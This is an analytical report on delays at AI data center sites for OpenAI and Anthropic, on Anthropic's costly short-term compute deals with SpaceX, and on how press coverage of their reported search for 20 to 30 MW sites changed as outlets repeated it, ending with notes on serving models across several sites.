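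In September Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. The notice would let Oracle postpone payments if the campus misses its 2028 target (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Oracle also said the project "remains on our planned schedule", which can only mean a later schedule than the one from 2025. In October Oracle was considering trucking in natural gas (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). Later that month, construction of the on-site power system had not started because the state had not decided on its air permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*).

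The site in Shackelford County, Texas, near Abilene, is harder to judge because sources differ on how much of it was due in 2026. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that the site would probably miss its date, based on data from SynMax, a company that analyzes satellite images. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the story, the whole 1.4 GW was due in the second half of 2026, and SynMax thought that at most one building would be ready by then. But according to Epoch AI, the developer, Vantage, had promised only the first building for late 2026, in which case the project would be on time if one of its ten buildings were ready in December.

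Even the first building at OpenAI's Shackelford site now looks likely to be slightly late. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* cites a construction completion date of 15 February 2027 from state filings. It adds six months for installation and testing, which puts the first working chips in August 2027 and the tenth building in November 2028. Most of OpenAI's wait there is therefore ordinary building time.

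In September 2025, OpenAI said that the Milam County site and a smaller one in Lordstown, Ohio, would reach a combined 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027. Epoch AI's median would put Milam at 1 GW around the start of 2028, but Epoch projects the end of 2028 because it considers delays more likely than speedups. The first building could still be ready much earlier, since filings gave its delivery date as October 2026.

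In April, all three companies involved in the Texas sites denied any delays. OpenAI called its build-out "on schedule", Oracle said each data center it was developing for OpenAI was moving forward on time, and SB Energy said the same of Milam. By then, Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene had already passed their permit date. In December 2025, Oracle had also pushed several of OpenAI's sites back from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*. A company that has revised its schedule can truthfully say it is on schedule, so such statements are weak evidence about the original dates.

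The best counterexample is the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon started work on 18 buildings there around the same time Crusoe started at Abilene. It finished the first 500 MW in June 2025, and in March 2026 the site passed 1 GW, five times what Abilene had at the time, according to Cleanview's analysis of satellite images. New Carlisle runs on grid power, while OpenAI's partners built power plants because they thought the grid would be too slow.

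The best-documented missed dates are at sites for OpenAI, but Anthropic was also looking for small sites, even though its largest known site was built unusually fast. Delays at its other sites may have contributed, but Anthropic also underestimated demand, which could explain the search even without delays.

### How much US capacity is late

Estimates for the whole industry range from almost none of it to about half. They differ mainly in what they count as a project.

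In February 2026, the energy research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data center projects due that year, with 16 GW of demand, and expected 30 to 50 percent of them to be delayed, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes the count as worldwide and reports that up to 11 GW of the year's capacity showed no sign of construction. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so little of that capacity could open in 2026. Sightline also found that more than a quarter of 110 projects had been late in 2025, which is stronger evidence than the forecast because it records actual delays. Nearly 6 GW still came online in 2025, the most ever, and Sightline expected 2026 to exceed that.

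SynMax, which tracks construction progress, found that about 40 percent of the US projects due in 2026 were at risk, with major projects likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months. It looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations in satellite images, and checks them against permits, company statements and interviews. In *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem*, SynMax counts a project as delayed if construction is behind the online date in the company's earnings guidance or in the records of SynMax's partner IIR Energy. By that measure, several projects were ahead of schedule for the next few quarters. But companies had moved about 4.5 GW to late 2027, and many of those sites had not cleared their land as early as projects due at the end of 2025 had.

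Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecast in May that 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years would open on time. This is close to the pessimistic end of Sightline's range, though Goldman's forecast covers a longer period and includes cancellations.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the claim that half of US capacity for 2026 is late or canceled. News outlets had based it on another Sightline figure, which showed only 5 GW under construction out of about 12 GW due in the US in 2026. SemiAnalysis counted more than 5 GW under construction by the two largest cloud companies alone. It also argues that most of the "late" projects were never serious. For example, one company announced a 5 GW campus in Texas, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images have shown no physical progress. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's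 forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for sites that the large cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for colocation.

That is good evidence that the industry is building roughly what informed buyers expected, but not that developers meet their own schedules, because SemiAnalysis had already replaced many of the developers' dates with its own later estimates. The same article describes long delays in New Mexico, New Jersey and Denton. SemiAnalysis also sells its forecast, so it has a reason to present cruder estimates as worthless.

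A quarter or more of projects probably miss their announced dates, and the share is probably much lower among sites with land, power, permits and an experienced builder. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent sites that have a real prospect of opening, so the figure of one half probably overstates their risk of delay. But SemiAnalysis finds that developers new to data centers tend to set optimistic schedules even for advanced projects, and several of Anthropic's landlords, such as Riot Platforms and Hut 8, come from cryptocurrency mining.

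### Local opposition and the November votes

Local opposition has stopped few large projects that were already under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that it usually adds months to hearings, permits and land rights, as in New Mexico. Most of the projects it stopped had no equipment on order and no grid connection. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills for moratoriums on new construction permits. Four Indiana counties had adopted their own, but none of those counties had any data centers. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, in a state with less than 5 MW of data center capacity planned.

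Opposition has since become much broader. On 3 November 2026, voters sided with limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. In the other 40, voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding.

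*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Residents also worry about water, noise and land use. A Gallup survey in March had found that 71 percent of US adults opposed an AI data center in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

The votes are unlikely to delay most of the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic already have under construction, because they mainly affect future projects in individual towns. Lordstown, for example, had banned future data centers by April, but OpenAI's site there remained on Epoch AI's list of active projects. Delays are more likely later, as developers run out of places that will accept a large campus.

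Some of the new rules leave room for small sites. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only data centers that use more than 25 MW, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Grove City, also in Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 20 MW, 50 acres or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A 20 MW site could therefore avoid the four bans and, if it stayed within the land and water limits, the Grove City vote, while a 30 MW site would be banned in the first four cities and need a vote in Grove City. These limits may give developers a new reason to build small, but the votes came more than six weeks after CNBC reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already looking for small sites.

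## What waiting costs, and the short-term compute bought in the meantime

When a data center opens late, the tenant loses what it would have earned there, minus the rent it doesn't yet have to pay. Anthropic has disclosed enough about its revenue and compute bill for a rough estimate of that loss. Its contracts also show how much it will pay to avoid waiting. About half of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on short-term compute, which is capacity rented for a short or cancellable period, usually at a higher price, until long-term capacity arrives. Most of that money probably went to SpaceX.

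### The SpaceX contracts

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also develops the Grok AI models and owns two large data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, SpaceX could spare the site because network delays and mismatched chips had made it hard to connect to its other data centers. Anthropic got its first capacity there within weeks instead of waiting for a new site.

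Verdict reported that the companies soon extended the arrangement to Colossus II. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX handed over the capacity, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Bloomberg (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. By June the contracts covered about 325,000 GPUs.

Either company could end the contracts on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", meaning that SpaceX, the seller, had asked for it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX telling the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, SpaceX could use the capacity for its own models or easily find other customers, because frontier AI compute was scarce.

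The contracts then grew quickly. By late September they were worth up to $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's prospectus put the maximum at $120.5 billion, with terms extending into 2029. Once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December, the combined fee would be about $3.1 billion a month, roughly two and a half times the June fee. That comes to $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

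The later terms also bind both companies for longer. Neither can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March under the other. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the earliest exits would be in early April and at the end of May. The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum, and Anthropic would pay far less if either company left early. Anthropic's filing of 10 November repeated these terms, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

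SpaceX has found other customers for its spare capacity. Google agreed to pay it $920 million a month until June 2029, about $30 billion in total, according to *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026), whose title uses Singapore dollars. The article dates the first payment to October 2025, but the total only fits a start in October 2026. The startup Reflection AI will pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). Google builds data centers and designs its own AI chips, so its contract suggests that the shortage of ready capacity extended well beyond companies that had planned badly.

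OpenAI's spending on short-term compute is harder to determine because the company has not published a prospectus. The journalist Ed Zitron made public its audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. They showed $34 billion of costs on $13.07 billion of revenue, with close to half of the costs paid to Microsoft, Cape Fear Advisors reports. Those totals don't show whether OpenAI paid extra for quick delivery, so the estimates below use Anthropic's figures.

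### Short-term compute in Anthropic's accounts

In its amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic reported spending $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. It said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but did not disclose the price difference.

Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense rose 77 percent from the second quarter to the third, reaching $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47 percent. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported in *Anthropic, Amended* that compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some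 charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 percent.

Anthropic blamed the lower margin mainly on short-term compute, but its operating loss also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after paying for the expensive compute. Nolan also points out that its adjusted profit rose slightly in dollars.

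Anthropic did not name the supplier, but SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer had paid it $5.03 billion in the same quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. If the two figures cover the same payments, SpaceX supplied nearly all of the short-term compute, and Anthropic had spent very little on similar terms elsewhere by the end of September. Any small sites it was discussing that month were not yet a significant expense.

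Short-term capacity often costs more because the owner risks having no tenant when the contract ends and has less time to recover the price of chips that quickly become outdated. SpaceX asked for the short term and expected to find other customers easily, so it seems to have worried little about losing a tenant. Much of the premium was therefore probably for getting scarce compute immediately.

Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its Anthropic Direct facilities open. But SpaceX could leave both contracts by the end of May 2027, and much of the long-term capacity will come later or is still uncertain. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can still be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding financing or a site. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that amount by September 2027. Relying on a supplier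 that can leave on 90 days' notice gives Anthropic another reason to look for sites that can open soon.

### Prices per megawatt-year

Contracts of different sizes and lengths are easier to compare by the price of one megawatt for one year. The terms of Anthropic's Monarch contract with Nscale, as reported by Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, give:

$45 billion ÷ 6 years ÷ 460 MW = about $16.3 million per megawatt-year

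In *Anthropic*, an analysis for the research firm 22V, Peterson (2026) puts both the Nscale and Lambda contracts, which use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, at about $16 million. The same analysis puts a powered shell at only $2 million.

SpaceX's price per megawatt is harder to estimate because the June terms specify GPUs, not megawatts. Colossus 1 has about 1.4 kW of capacity per GPU. At that rate, 325,000 GPUs would need roughly 440 MW, and $15 billion a year would be $34 million per megawatt-year. The chips at Colossus II are mostly newer and probably use more power. If each of the additional GPUs needs 2 kW, the total is about 510 MW and the price falls to $29 million.

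| Contract | What the customer gets | Price per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, June 2026 terms | Compute, cancellable on 90 days' notice | Roughly $29 million to $34 million |
| Monarch | Compute for six years | $16.3 million |
| Tydal, Norway | Compute | About $13.8 million |
| Tydal, Norway | Building lease | About $2.4 million |
| Riot Platforms | Site lease for 20 years | About $2.4 million |

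The Riot row uses Parekh's figure of $9 billion for the 191 MW site. Parekh calls it a computing deal, but $2.4 million per megawatt-year can hardly cover the chips.

Chips account for most of the difference between a compute contract and a building lease. Parekh estimates that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs at least $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. A powered shell is roughly $10 million of that, leaving $40 million for chips, networking and other equipment. Spread over Monarch's six years, the equipment costs about $6.7 million a year. The building adds perhaps $2.4 million, and electricity at a typical American wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour adds $0.4 million. The remaining $6.8 million or so would have to cover Nscale's interest, staff, repairs and profit. The remainder is probably smaller, since $50 billion is the low end of Parekh's estimate.

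By this measure, SpaceX charged Anthropic about twice as much as Nscale will. If Anthropic bought all $5.0 billion of its short-term compute at twice the long-term price, it paid a premium of about $2.5 billion for the quarter. These figures are only a rough guide, because Monarch's newer chips will do more work per megawatt. SpaceX charges less per GPU, about $46,000 a year compared with roughly $60,000 at Monarch, but Monarch's GPUs are much more capable.

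### What 25 MW could earn

At Monarch's price, 25 MW of compute would cost about $34 million a month. By Forlini's figures, Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about $2.07 of revenue per dollar of compute. If 25 MW earned revenue at the same average rate, it would bring in about $70 million a month. Waiting would then cost Anthropic $36 million a month after rent, or about $430 million a year.

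The average changes quickly, though. In the third quarter Anthropic earned only $1.72 per dollar of compute. At that rate, monthly revenue from 25 MW would fall to $58 million.

An average can also be a poor guide to what the next megawatt would earn, because much of Anthropic's compute goes to research that brings in no immediate revenue. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, compute cost $2.4 billion for serving customers and another $9.7 billion for research and development. Those figures can't both be right as separate compute costs, because together they would put first-quarter compute at $6.5 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's entire operating expenses for that quarter. The $9.7 billion is more likely the total compute bill, which would mean that about a quarter went to serving customers.

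Anthropic's first-half revenue was $16.3 billion, or almost $6.80 for each dollar spent on serving customers. At that ratio, a 25 MW site used only for inference could bring in as much as $230 million a month, but only if customers were waiting to buy all its output. That revenue would also depend on models Anthropic had to pay to train elsewhere.

Hut 8 is building a 330 MW campus in Louisiana that will provide 245 MW of usable compute for Anthropic, starting in the second quarter of 2027. Parekh, summarizing Vaughan's article on the economics of Anthropic's data centers, estimates that opening the campus a month early could bring Anthropic at least $1.3 billion of extra revenue if it used the whole site for inference. At the same rate per megawatt, a 25 MW site would bring in $98 million a month if the 25 MW is facility power, or $133 million if the computers can use all of it.

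According to the same analysis, leasing the Louisiana chips would cost roughly $200 million a month, for a gross margin of about 85 percent. That looks low next to Monarch's price, at which 245 MW would cost $333 million a month and 330 MW $448 million. The Louisiana chips will be Google's TPUs, which may be cheaper than NVIDIA's. Even at Monarch's price, the margin would be between 65 and 75 percent, so the case for opening early doesn't depend on the lower cost.

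The assumption that all the compute goes to inference matters more. Parekh notes that Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training in 2026 as on inference. Peterson assumes that Anthropic has 2 GW of IT capacity, runs it at 60 percent utilization and sells half of the output, which brings in $45 billion a year. At that rate, 25 MW would bring in $47 million a month, or $94 million if Anthropic sold all of the output.

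| Basis of the estimate | Monthly revenue from 25 MW |
|---|---|
| Peterson, half of the output sold | $47 million |
| Anthropic's average, third quarter of 2026 | $58 million |
| Anthropic's average, second quarter of 2026 | $70 million |
| Peterson, all of the output sold | $94 million |
| Louisiana estimate, by facility power | $98 million |
| Louisiana estimate, by usable compute | $133 million |
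| First-half revenue per dollar of serving customers | $230 million |

While demand exceeds supply, about $100 million a month seems a reasonable estimate of the cost of waiting for a small site used only for inference. Two of the estimates arrive at roughly that figure using different methods, though both rely on analysts' assumptions about prices and use.

There are also reasons the next megawatt might earn less than the average. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar of compute came with only about $1.26 of extra revenue. Much of that compute was expensive, and some went to research that may bring in revenue later, so the same money spent at Monarch's price should bring in more. But price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the two quarters.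 And most customers pay for what they use, so Anthropic would earn nothing extra from a new site if its existing chips could handle every request.

### How much extra to pay for an earlier start

At the second-quarter average, Anthropic could pay up to $70 million a month for 25 MW, just over double Monarch's price, before the compute cost more than it earned. At the third-quarter average, it could pay at most about 72 percent more than Monarch's price. Either amount would leave nothing for salaries or other costs, so a sensible buyer would pay well below both.

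At SpaceX's June price, 25 MW would cost between $61 million and $71 million a month, close to the second-quarter limit. Anthropic then more than doubled its commitment to SpaceX, so it probably expected the extra compute to earn more than average, or to be worth the price for training better models.

A longer contract makes a high premium harder to justify. Suppose Anthropic can rent a small site now, or wait a year for the same amount of compute at Monarch's price. The small site earns extra revenue only during that year. After that, it takes the place of compute that Anthropic could have rented for $34 million a month. The highest monthly price worth paying is then:

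$34 million + $36 million × (months gained ÷ months in the contract)

The limit is $70 million a month if the small site's contract lasts one year, but only about $41 million, a premium of 21 percent, if it lasts five. Much of the value of a cancellable contract like the one with SpaceX is that the buyer can stop paying the premium when cheaper capacity opens. A small site on a long lease would have to cost much closer to the normal price, unless Anthropic expected to need both sites for the whole five years.

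Electricity prices matter much less than an earlier opening date. At $50 per megawatt-hour, running 25 MW around the clock costs about $0.9 million a month. Quadrupling the price would add $2.7 million a month, or 8 percent of the compute rent at Monarch's price. At the second-quarter average, Anthropic loses more than that by waiting three days.

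## The September 2026 report: who said what

A company that loses tens of millions of dollars for each month it waits for 25 MW has an obvious reason to want small sites that open early. The evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for such sites comes entirely from CNBC's 18 September story, which relied on anonymous sources. Other outlets repeated the story within hours, and some changed it. By the following week, one outlet had run a headline saying that the companies were scrambling for small data centers while their gigawatt projects lagged.

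### Four or five anonymous people

By 李's count, four people told CNBC that Anthropic had sought capacity in blocks of 20 to 30 MW in the UK and the Nordic countries. Two of the four said that OpenAI had also been looking in the Nordics. Only one person said that both companies had discussed deals of that size in the United States.

The accounts disagree about who that person was. Santos (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI pursue smaller AI data center deals*, attributes the claim about the American talks to "another person", as 李 does, which would make five people in all. 东方财富网's *数据中心需求生变* (2026) attributes it to one of the people already cited, who understood that such talks were taking place. If that wording is faithful to the original, the person may have heard about the American talks secondhand.

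The count of four is also less certain than it looks, because only 李 gives it. Santos refers to "people with knowledge of the discussions", and 东方财富网 to several people. 李 makes mistakes elsewhere, dating Anthropic's agreement with Nscale to August 2025 instead of August 2026 and once crediting Structure Research with a forecast by the property company JLL.

The sources asked for anonymity because the negotiations were private. None of the fuller accounts specifies whether the sources worked for the AI companies, landlords or brokers. An owner with 25 MW to rent would benefit from a story that OpenAI and Anthropic want exactly that much. Several people agreed about Anthropic, so the talks probably happened, but it is hard to tell how serious they were. In Santos's account, Anthropic "explored" agreements and OpenAI was "evaluating" opportunities, which could mean anything from a first inquiry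 to a nearly finished contract. Companies that need gigawatts presumably look at many sites they never rent.

The number of articles about the talks adds nothing to the evidence, because the articles appear to share a source. Neither Santos nor 东方财富网 mentions CNBC, but both contain the same claims, OpenAI statement and analyst's comments as ServerNews' *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026), which credits CNBC. All three also give OpenAI's commitment in Ohio as 8 GW, a figure their writers are unlikely to have reached separately, since reports of its August lease there gave 10 GW.

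### OpenAI's statement and an analyst's explanation

OpenAI's spokesperson told CNBC that the company was building a diversified compute portfolio to meet growing global demand for AI. The spokesperson said that OpenAI talks to a range of partners because workloads differ in the infrastructure they need, and that it judges each opportunity by its own requirements and by performance, reliability, timing and cost. The company would not discuss particular negotiations. Anthropic declined to comment.

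OpenAI's statement fits a search for small sites, but it would be just as true without one. Timing is only one of the criteria it lists, and the spokesperson did not mention late projects. That omission is weak evidence, since a company is unlikely to volunteer that its sites are late, and in April OpenAI had called its build-out "on schedule". Anthropic's silence is even less informative, because the company published its prospectus five weeks later, and companies preparing to sell shares usually say little in public.

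The story's explanation came from Jabez Tan, head of research at Structure Research, who said smaller deals are often attractive because they provide usable capacity sooner. Taking a few megawatts at a site that already has power can be more practical than waiting for a larger block in one place. Several small blocks can add up to a lot of capacity for work that can run at separate sites.

Tan was describing the market in general, and none of the accounts suggests that Tan knew about these talks. "A few megawatts" is also much less than 20 or 30, and existing buildings with 3 MW to spare are surely more common than buildings with 25.

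The argument does not depend on delays at large sites. A powered hall in Norway might be usable in 2026, whereas OpenAI's Ohio campus won't open until 2028 even if it is on schedule.

### What a block of 20 to 30 MW could be

Judging by the fuller accounts, CNBC's sources did not disclose a signed contract, site, supplier, price, opening date or number of deals. A single 25 MW deal would make little difference to either company, but a dozen would provide 300 MW, about as much as SpaceX's Colossus 1.

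The companies may not have wanted small buildings. The range of 20 to 30 MW describes the size of a deal, and the capacity could be one hall in a much larger data center or the first phase of a new one. Large deals can also cover only part of a site. Capelouto reported that Anthropic's contract at Monarch covers one of three buildings. A hall in a working data center could be ready much sooner than a new building of the same size.

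The price is impossible to guess without knowing the supplier. Leasing only the building for 25 MW would cost Anthropic about $5 million a month at the rate Riot Platforms is charging it, compared with $34 million for compute at Monarch's rate.

Anthropic may already have had a Nordic site by then. On 5 August, six weeks before CNBC's story, Fossen (2026) reported in *Anthropic er trolig kunden i Tydal* that the company was probably the unnamed customer of the Tydal Data Center in Norway, which is to provide AI services to Europe. The fuller accounts of the September talks don't mention Tydal, so it is unclear whether the site is connected to them.

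### How the story changed as outlets repeated it

Most of the shortest versions emphasize one aspect of the story. ПРАЙМ's *Anthropic и OpenAI ищут более мелкие центры обработки данных* (2026) presents the search as part of a race to deploy capacity, and Sostav.ru's *Anthropic и OpenAI начали искать ЦОДы меньшей мощности для ИИ* (2026) connects it to growing demand for inference.

Two later versions moved further from the original. Tom's Hardware published Uko's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (2026) on 22 September. InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic шукають невеликі дата-центри для ШІ* (2026) followed two days later. InternetUA took its text from another Ukrainian site, which cited Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication that was itself following CNBC.

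| Account | Date | Small deals compared with large ones | Where delays or long waits come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos | 18 September | "Alongside" the large commitments | Only in a sentence about Crusoe |
| 东方财富网 | 18 September | The companies are "also" looking for small deals | Only in a sentence about Crusoe |
| 李 | 18 September | "Turning to" small sites in the summary, adding to large ones in the text | In a sentence about Crusoe, and in a remark about filling in until large projects open |
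| ServerNews | 20 September | "Switched" in the headline, "also" interested in the text | Only in a sentence about Crusoe |
| Uko | 22 September | "Scramble" in the headline | In the headline |
| InternetUA | 24 September | Small sites complement large ones | Large sites take a long time to build and connect |

"Switched" is wrong because Anthropic was still pursuing large deals. Two days before CNBC's story, 李 had covered Anthropic's first data center lease in Australia, at a site that ServerNews described as one of the largest in the world. ServerNews also put Anthropic's agreements over 11 months at 14.8 GW, for $517 billion. Ten blocks of 30 MW would be 2 percent of that capacity. In October, a month after the supposed switch, DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* reported that Anthropic was negotiating another agreement as expensive as the first.

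The word "scramble" is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic was clearly in a hurry, given how much it was spending on short-term compute. But CNBC's sources described the talks as exploratory, and the accounts give no indication of a rush to sign deals.

InternetUA adds that small sites can be closer to users, a motive absent from the fuller accounts. That may be an advantage for some services, but nobody close to the talks is on record as mentioning it.

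### Where the delays came from

The mention of delays came from a report about Crusoe, which built OpenAI's Abilene site. On 17 September, the day before CNBC's story, The Wall Street Journal reported that Crusoe was investing in smaller data centers. CNBC mentioned this near the end of its story. In Santos's version, Crusoe's small facilities are meant to be faster and cheaper to build than larger projects, which are facing delays across the United States.

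That sentence is about what Crusoe sells. TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026) retells the Journal's report in more detail and explains that shortages of power, labor and construction resources can delay traditional projects. Crusoe is in a good position to know, because its later buildings at Abilene fell behind schedule, according to Cleanview. But it had also just raised $3.9 billion and wanted customers for its small facilities. In TechSpot's account, Crusoe's chief executive argues that inference doesn't need a campus the size of Abilene, but doesn't discuss why OpenAI or Anthropic might want 20 or 30 MW.

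Santos and 东方财富网 compare small facilities with delayed large ones. 李 changed the sentence slightly to say that the small ones help reduce the impact of the delays. In a separate passage, 李 adds that scattered capacity can supplement an AI company's compute until its large projects open. 李 doesn't attribute this to anyone, so it is probably 李's own inference. It is sensible, but it would hold even if no project were late.

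Uko's headline then linked the problem directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, who "scramble for smaller data centers as massive gigawatt projects lag". The wording is ambiguous, because "as" can mean "while" or "because", and "lag" doesn't have to mean late. Most readers will probably take it to mean that late projects forced the companies to look for small sites. The surrounding text is milder. The second half of the headline describes the large sites only as under construction, and the line underneath reads "Demand is the immediate concern". The article's web address says the companies are seeking small deals "to meet current demand". Web addresses often preserve an earlier headline, so an editor may have replaced a version about demand with one about lagging projects.

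### Local resistance and the European market

According to the fuller accounts, large projects are also difficult because communities in the United States and elsewhere increasingly resist them and because much of Europe is short of land and power.

Local opponents blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects in the second quarter of 2026, according to Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*. That is about 1.4 GW of capacity if the figure includes chips, at $50 billion per gigawatt, or nearly 7 GW if it covers only powered shells, at $10 billion per gigawatt. A blocked project makes the next large site harder to find, but unlike a late project, it doesn't explain a shortage in 2026 unless OpenAI or Anthropic had been counting on it.

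The European shortage may explain more about these talks. The Next Web (2026) reported figures from the property company CBRE showing that Europe added only about 700 MW of data center capacity in the second quarter. A block the size of Anthropic's at Monarch would have taken about two thirds of it. CBRE blames a lack of power, and analysts at RaboResearch found that connecting a new site in the most congested markets can take ten years or more. They say waits are significantly shorter in the Nordic countries. A company that wants capacity in Europe soon may ask for 20 or 30 MW because larger blocks are rarely available, even if all its American sites are on time.

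The locations also fit the delay explanation poorly. The best-supported talks were about the UK and the Nordics, while the best-documented delays are in Texas and New Mexico. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because a site in Norway could handle some of the inference planned for a delayed one in Texas. But no source, named or anonymous, in the fuller accounts of CNBC's story gives delays as the reason for the search.

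## What AI work can run on 20 to 30 megawatts

OpenAI and Anthropic can use small sites to answer users' requests, because a complete working copy of a large model needs only a server or a few racks, and 25 MW can power about 100 racks. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, needs a larger site because it takes far more chips working together. Reinforcement learning, an increasingly important stage of training, is easier to divide among sites because most of its computing is inference, which means running the model to produce outputs.

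### How a model answers a request

A large model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To respond quickly, GPUs have to keep all the weights in their own memory, and a large model has too many for one chip. DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 671 billion. At one byte each, they take up 671 GB, while an NVIDIA H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, enough to hold the weights and leave 457 GB for data about requests in progress. vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek R1*, uses this setup by default.

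When a prompt arrives, the chips first read all of it at once, in a stage called prefill. For each token and each layer of the model, they store two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that they don't have to process the same text again. In the next stage, decode, the chips use the model's weights and the KV cache to produce one token, add its keys and values to the cache, and repeat until the answer is complete. If the user sends another message, the chips can reuse the cache and read only the new text. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) explains that prefill is limited by how fast the chips can calculate, and decode by memory, so many operators run the two stages on separate groups of chips.

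DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so at one byte each, the GPUs have to read 37 GB from memory per token. A GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 racks can read 8 TB per second, according to *LatentMoE* (2026). If one such GPU could hold the whole model, it would need at least 4.6 milliseconds per token, or at most 216 tokens a second for a single user. Using several GPUs is faster because each reads only part of the weights. Operators also process many users' requests together, so one read of the weights serves all of them.

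Chips that run a model together have to exchange results at every layer. *LatentMoE* gives the example of a model with 235 billion weights on 64 GPUs, few enough to use the fast links inside one rack. Each GPU can send 900 GB per second over those links. A 200-gigabit-per-second line between two data centers carries only 25 GB per second, which all the chips would have to share. One copy of a model therefore belongs in one rack or a few adjacent ones, though separate copies can be in different countries.

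Published setups for running AI models are much smaller than a 20 to 30 MW campus. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, used 96 H100 GPUs in 12 servers. They reached 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per server. A 25 MW site has room for 75 times as many GPUs, of a much newer type. SemiAnalysis' *deepseekv4 16t day 0 to day 43 performance* covers tests of the newer DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on GB200 racks. The model can also run on a single server of H20 chips. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second on such a server when it handles one request at a time.

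OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models, but one Vera Rubin rack, with about 20 TB of GPU memory, could hold a model with ten times as many weights as DeepSeek V4. Compressed to half a byte per weight, that model would take up 8 TB and leave most of the rack free for stored context. Even if each copy needed two racks, a 25 MW site could hold about 50 copies.

### Serving one model from several sites

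Cloud companies already divide inference between sites. Amazon's Bedrock service can send a request to any of several AWS regions, either within one part of the world or globally, according to *HACO* (2026). The customer always uses the same address, and Amazon chooses where the model runs.

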